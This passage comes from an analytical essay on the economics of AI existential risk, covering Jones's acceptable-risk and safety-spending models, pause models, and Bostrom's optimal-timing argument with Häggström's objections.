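Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so winning would not prove them right about the 4–5% figure. Their argument is strongest on how quickly growth will rise, because it only requires the five conditions to fail for a decade or so.

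### What slower growth does to the cutoff

The table below uses Jones's second model to show how much these disagreements affect the acceptable risk. I calculated the figures by putting slower growth rates into his cutoff formula, assuming 2% growth without AI and no medical gains. The first two rows add Acemoglu's 0.1 percentage points and Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 to that 2%, and treat the increases as permanent. The third uses the middle of Moll and Imas's range.

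| Permanent growth with AI | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2.7% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 4.5% | 15% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |

With γ = 2, the first few points of extra growth raise the acceptable extinction risk the most. Going from 2% to 4.5% growth justifies a one-time risk of up to 2.9%, and going to 10% adds only another 2 percentage points. Under log utility, the cutoff depends much more on the growth rate and is less than half as high at 4.5% growth as at 10%.

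Even these cutoffs are too high, because they assume the faster growth lasts forever but the forecasts behind them cover only 10 or 15 years. If AI adds 0.1 points for ten years and growth then returns to 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 is about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600. The cutoff rises to 0.4% if AI adds 0.7 points for ten years, and to 1.8% if growth is 4.5% for 15 years.

TFP growth also differs from consumption growth, which Jones's formula uses. Higher productivity encourages investment, so output eventually grows by more than TFP. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of income was 42% in 2023. With that share, Zeira's formula implies that a permanent 0.7 points of TFP growth would become about 1.2 points of output growth, which would raise the cutoff from 1.1% to 1.7%. Consumption may lag behind output at first, because building the new machines uses output that could otherwise be consumed.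 Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may miss some of AI's effect on people's wellbeing.

Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation also implies a low cutoff for acceptable risk. If growth rises steadily from 2% today to 2.5% in 50 years and stays there, the cutoff is about 0.4% with γ = 2. If income instead became infinite after those 50 years, the cutoff would still be only 1.2%, because the benefit would be heavily discounted and ordinary growth would already have made people richer. The computer simulation gives a cutoff of roughly 4%.

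In the first model, society should switch the AI on only if g/δ is above 6, today's value of a year of life. With an annual extinction risk of 1%, growth must exceed 6% a year. At 4.5%, society should not switch it on under any of Jones's three utility functions, so the one-in-three result no longer holds.

Longer lives could still justify much larger risks, as they do in Jones's results, but weak links may slow medicine too. An AI might propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but testing them in patients could still take years.

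### Slow benefits, fast harm

Balsinde's summary of the February talk presents slow growth as good news because it may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk before the explosion. Jones gives a reason to doubt this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may make the harm come sooner, since damaging one link is enough to break a chain, while making it much stronger requires strengthening nearly every link.

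His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and little else. By the arithmetic above, infinitely good software would make the country at most about 2% richer. A malicious user could use the same AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. On the Stanford podcast that McDowell introduced, Jones said that an AI able to match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer is either here already or less than five years away.

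This weakens the link between growth and danger that Jones starts from in "The AI Dilemma". An AI might be able to do catastrophic damage before it can make everyone rich. His second model places both the danger and the start of fast growth at the moment of adoption. If 10% growth arrives 20 years after the danger, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. With a 40-year delay, it falls to 1%.

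## Allowing for money or time spent on making AI safer

In the models so far, the risk is fixed. Society can accept a 1% risk or refuse the AI, but it can't pay to reduce the risk to 0.5%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should spend to make it less likely to kill them.

### The comparison with Covid

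Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. People cut back sharply on working, travelling and shopping, which cost the country nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests a similar sacrifice to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

Jones admits that the analogy with the pandemic is loose. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount to give up. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody has an equally dependable way to make a future AI safe.

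Using the value of a statistical life gives a similar figure. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. This assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

### How much to spend

People should keep moving money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use. Jones turns this into a rule:

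s/(1−s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the one-time risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V ($10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 a year). Multiplied together, they give 1.8%.

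In the full model, η depends on how much people already spend:

δ(x) = (1−φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

With no spending (x = 0), the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would eliminate a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1%, the danger arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

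Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. The best amount was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

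Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. This happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if either the share of the risk that spending can remove or the effectiveness of spending is cut to a fifth of its baseline value.

### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

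The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value that Jones places on a life. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which at that value is worth only about $33,000 to each person.

The March 2025 draft appears to mix its units. Its formula credits safety with ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's worth of lost consumption. Counting the cost in every year has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller:

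| Assumptions | Draft formula | Counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With the corrected arithmetic, the first dollar spent at the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. In the simulations, spending anything is worthwhile in roughly 15% of cases instead of 67%. The 1.8% from the simple rule becomes 0.18% a year if the spending lasts a decade. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, even for people who care only about themselves. The corrected arithmetic doesn't support that recommendation when the risk is 1%.

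A higher risk would justify spending more. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years, but if the risk over that period were that high, and spending reduced it as effectively as Jones assumes, spending 8% to 16% of GDP a year would be worthwhile.

The least certain input is how well safety spending works. Jones has no data on how far spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk, and he treats every value from 0% to 99% of the removable risk as equally likely. The percentages from his simulations therefore reflect the ranges he chose, not the odds that safety spending is a good idea.

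A break-even test does not require guessing the whole curve. Spending 0.1% of American GDP a year, about $30 billion, would cost 1% of one year's income over a decade. Jones values people's remaining life after those ten years at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the program would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.008 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of a 1% risk. A program ten times larger would have to remove about a twelfth of that risk.

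Jones's baseline fails both tests because, in his formula, the hundredth billion dollars spent is almost as effective as the first. In practice, research funders usually have a few unusually good projects to fund first. If AI safety is like that, spending tens of billions of dollars a year could easily be worthwhile, even where spending 15.8% of GDP would be far too much.

Companies have too little reason to spend money on AI safety, since most of the people they would protect are outside the company. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips that run AI to fund safety research.

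### Arguments that count only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue for much more spending without counting future generations. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. That is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. By the same arithmetic, the chance of dying in a catastrophe caused by AI is about 0.6%.

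They think governments should assess individual measures with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as governments already do for other policies. For pandemics, these measures include better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. This approach is more useful to a government than a figure for what share of GDP to spend, because each measure has a price and officials can reject the bad ones. But the effects of a stockpile of masks are much easier to estimate than those of a research program on AI's goals.

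Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations partly for political reasons. If governments valued preventing extinction mainly for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live later, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from today's citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction. They study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that eventually takes over the important decisions. With bounded utility, the planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a small risk, and might give up the AI altogether if no amount of spending could eliminate the risk. With unbounded utility, the planner might go ahead with the AI, as in Jones's first model, but would still pay a great deal for safety.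 Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

### Waiting until AI is safer

Society can also make AI safer by waiting to use it. In the post that added ordinary growth to Jones's first model, Houlden also let society pause before switching the AI on. A longer pause lowers the annual risk the AI poses once it is on. Consumption grows at 2% a year during the pause and 30% a year afterward.

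Jones first modeled a six-month pause that lowered the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, it raised welfare by as much as 3.3% or lowered it by around 0.4%. He then let society choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original table showed no benefit from pausing in many cases. In August 2025 he found that his program had stopped at solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is worthwhile in cases where the original table showed no benefit.

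With γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the best pause in Jones's model is about 14 years. By then the annual risk has fallen to a quarter of its starting level, and society can run the AI for about six years instead of two and a half. Yet welfare is only about 1% higher than without the pause, because with bounded utility neither the AI nor the delay makes an enormous difference to people who are already well off.

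Houlden's result depends on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer. He points out that a pause without any investment in safety research is unlikely to do so.

### Superintelligence as surgery

In Houlden's model, a pause mostly delays consumption. If AI could cure aging, a pause would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his earlier warnings about human extinction, focuses on these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building an AI far more capable than people to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could prevent most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

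His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. People today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live for another 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below 97%.

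The 97% limit is based only on average length of life. It assumes that a year of life 1,000 years from now is worth as much as next year, and that people would risk their lives for a small chance of an enormously long one. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the limit falls to 44%. Without discounting, the limit would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average life. Weak links in medicine matter less here than they did for Jones's growth benefits. If the cures took 20 years to arrive after the launch, the limit would still be 95%.

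Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. Each year of delay removes some of the danger, but about 2.5% of the people now alive die before they can benefit. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows the best waiting times.

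| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| *Launch once risk is below* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* |

When progress on safety is slow, the formula implies launching at a very high level of risk, because too many people would die waiting for the risk to fall. Faster progress makes it worth waiting for a much safer system. Raising the rate of progress from 10% to 50% a year cuts the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to 3.4%, so money for safety research matters here too.

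Bostrom's later versions add discounting, a better quality of life after the launch and some aversion to gambling with one's remaining years. Discounting alone favors waiting longer, while a better life afterwards favors launching earlier. The versions that recommend a brief pause assume that safety research will speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. Most of the easy gains come in the first weeks or months. It often makes sense to finish the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before full use, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

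Someone has to be able to stop at the right moment, though. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals by pausing, but he notes that the current lead is at most a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he worries that work would then move to the military or to less careful countries, or that a temporary ban would become permanent. Stopping too early might also make people unwilling to stop again when it mattered. He says his models by themselves don't justify any particular policy.

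### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out everyone who might live later. Many forum readers made the same complaint, and some called the premise sociopathic. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and wouldn't endorse that view as a complete guide. He has written several papers about future generations and thinks concern for people alive today deserves its own analysis.

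That is a fair defense of the exercise, but the advice changes considerably if people care even a little about those who come after them. One reader assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay then rises from 9 years to almost 22, and the risk at launch drops from 32% to 16%.

That reader also pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic would equally justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Jones's models also treat extinction as equivalent to individual deaths. Bostrom answered that 97% was only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under the assumptions of his simplest model, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing a risky technology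 to go ahead, and that some people care about how unequal the outcomes are. Those are good reasons to reject killing the 97%, but his formula leaves them out.

Several critics asked why Bostrom didn't estimate the chance of curing aging without superintelligence. He calculates that if death rates fell before the launch, people should wait longer, sometimes much longer if they discount the future only slightly. But he doesn't say how likely such a fall is. That likelihood matters a great deal, because the surgery comparison is only persuasive if no safer treatment is on the way.

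Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's formula maximizes. He expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. People have children, attachments and hopes for the world that a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but suggests that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents'.

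Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Jones's two models also leave out consent, since a single decision-maker chooses for everyone, including people who would have refused the risk.
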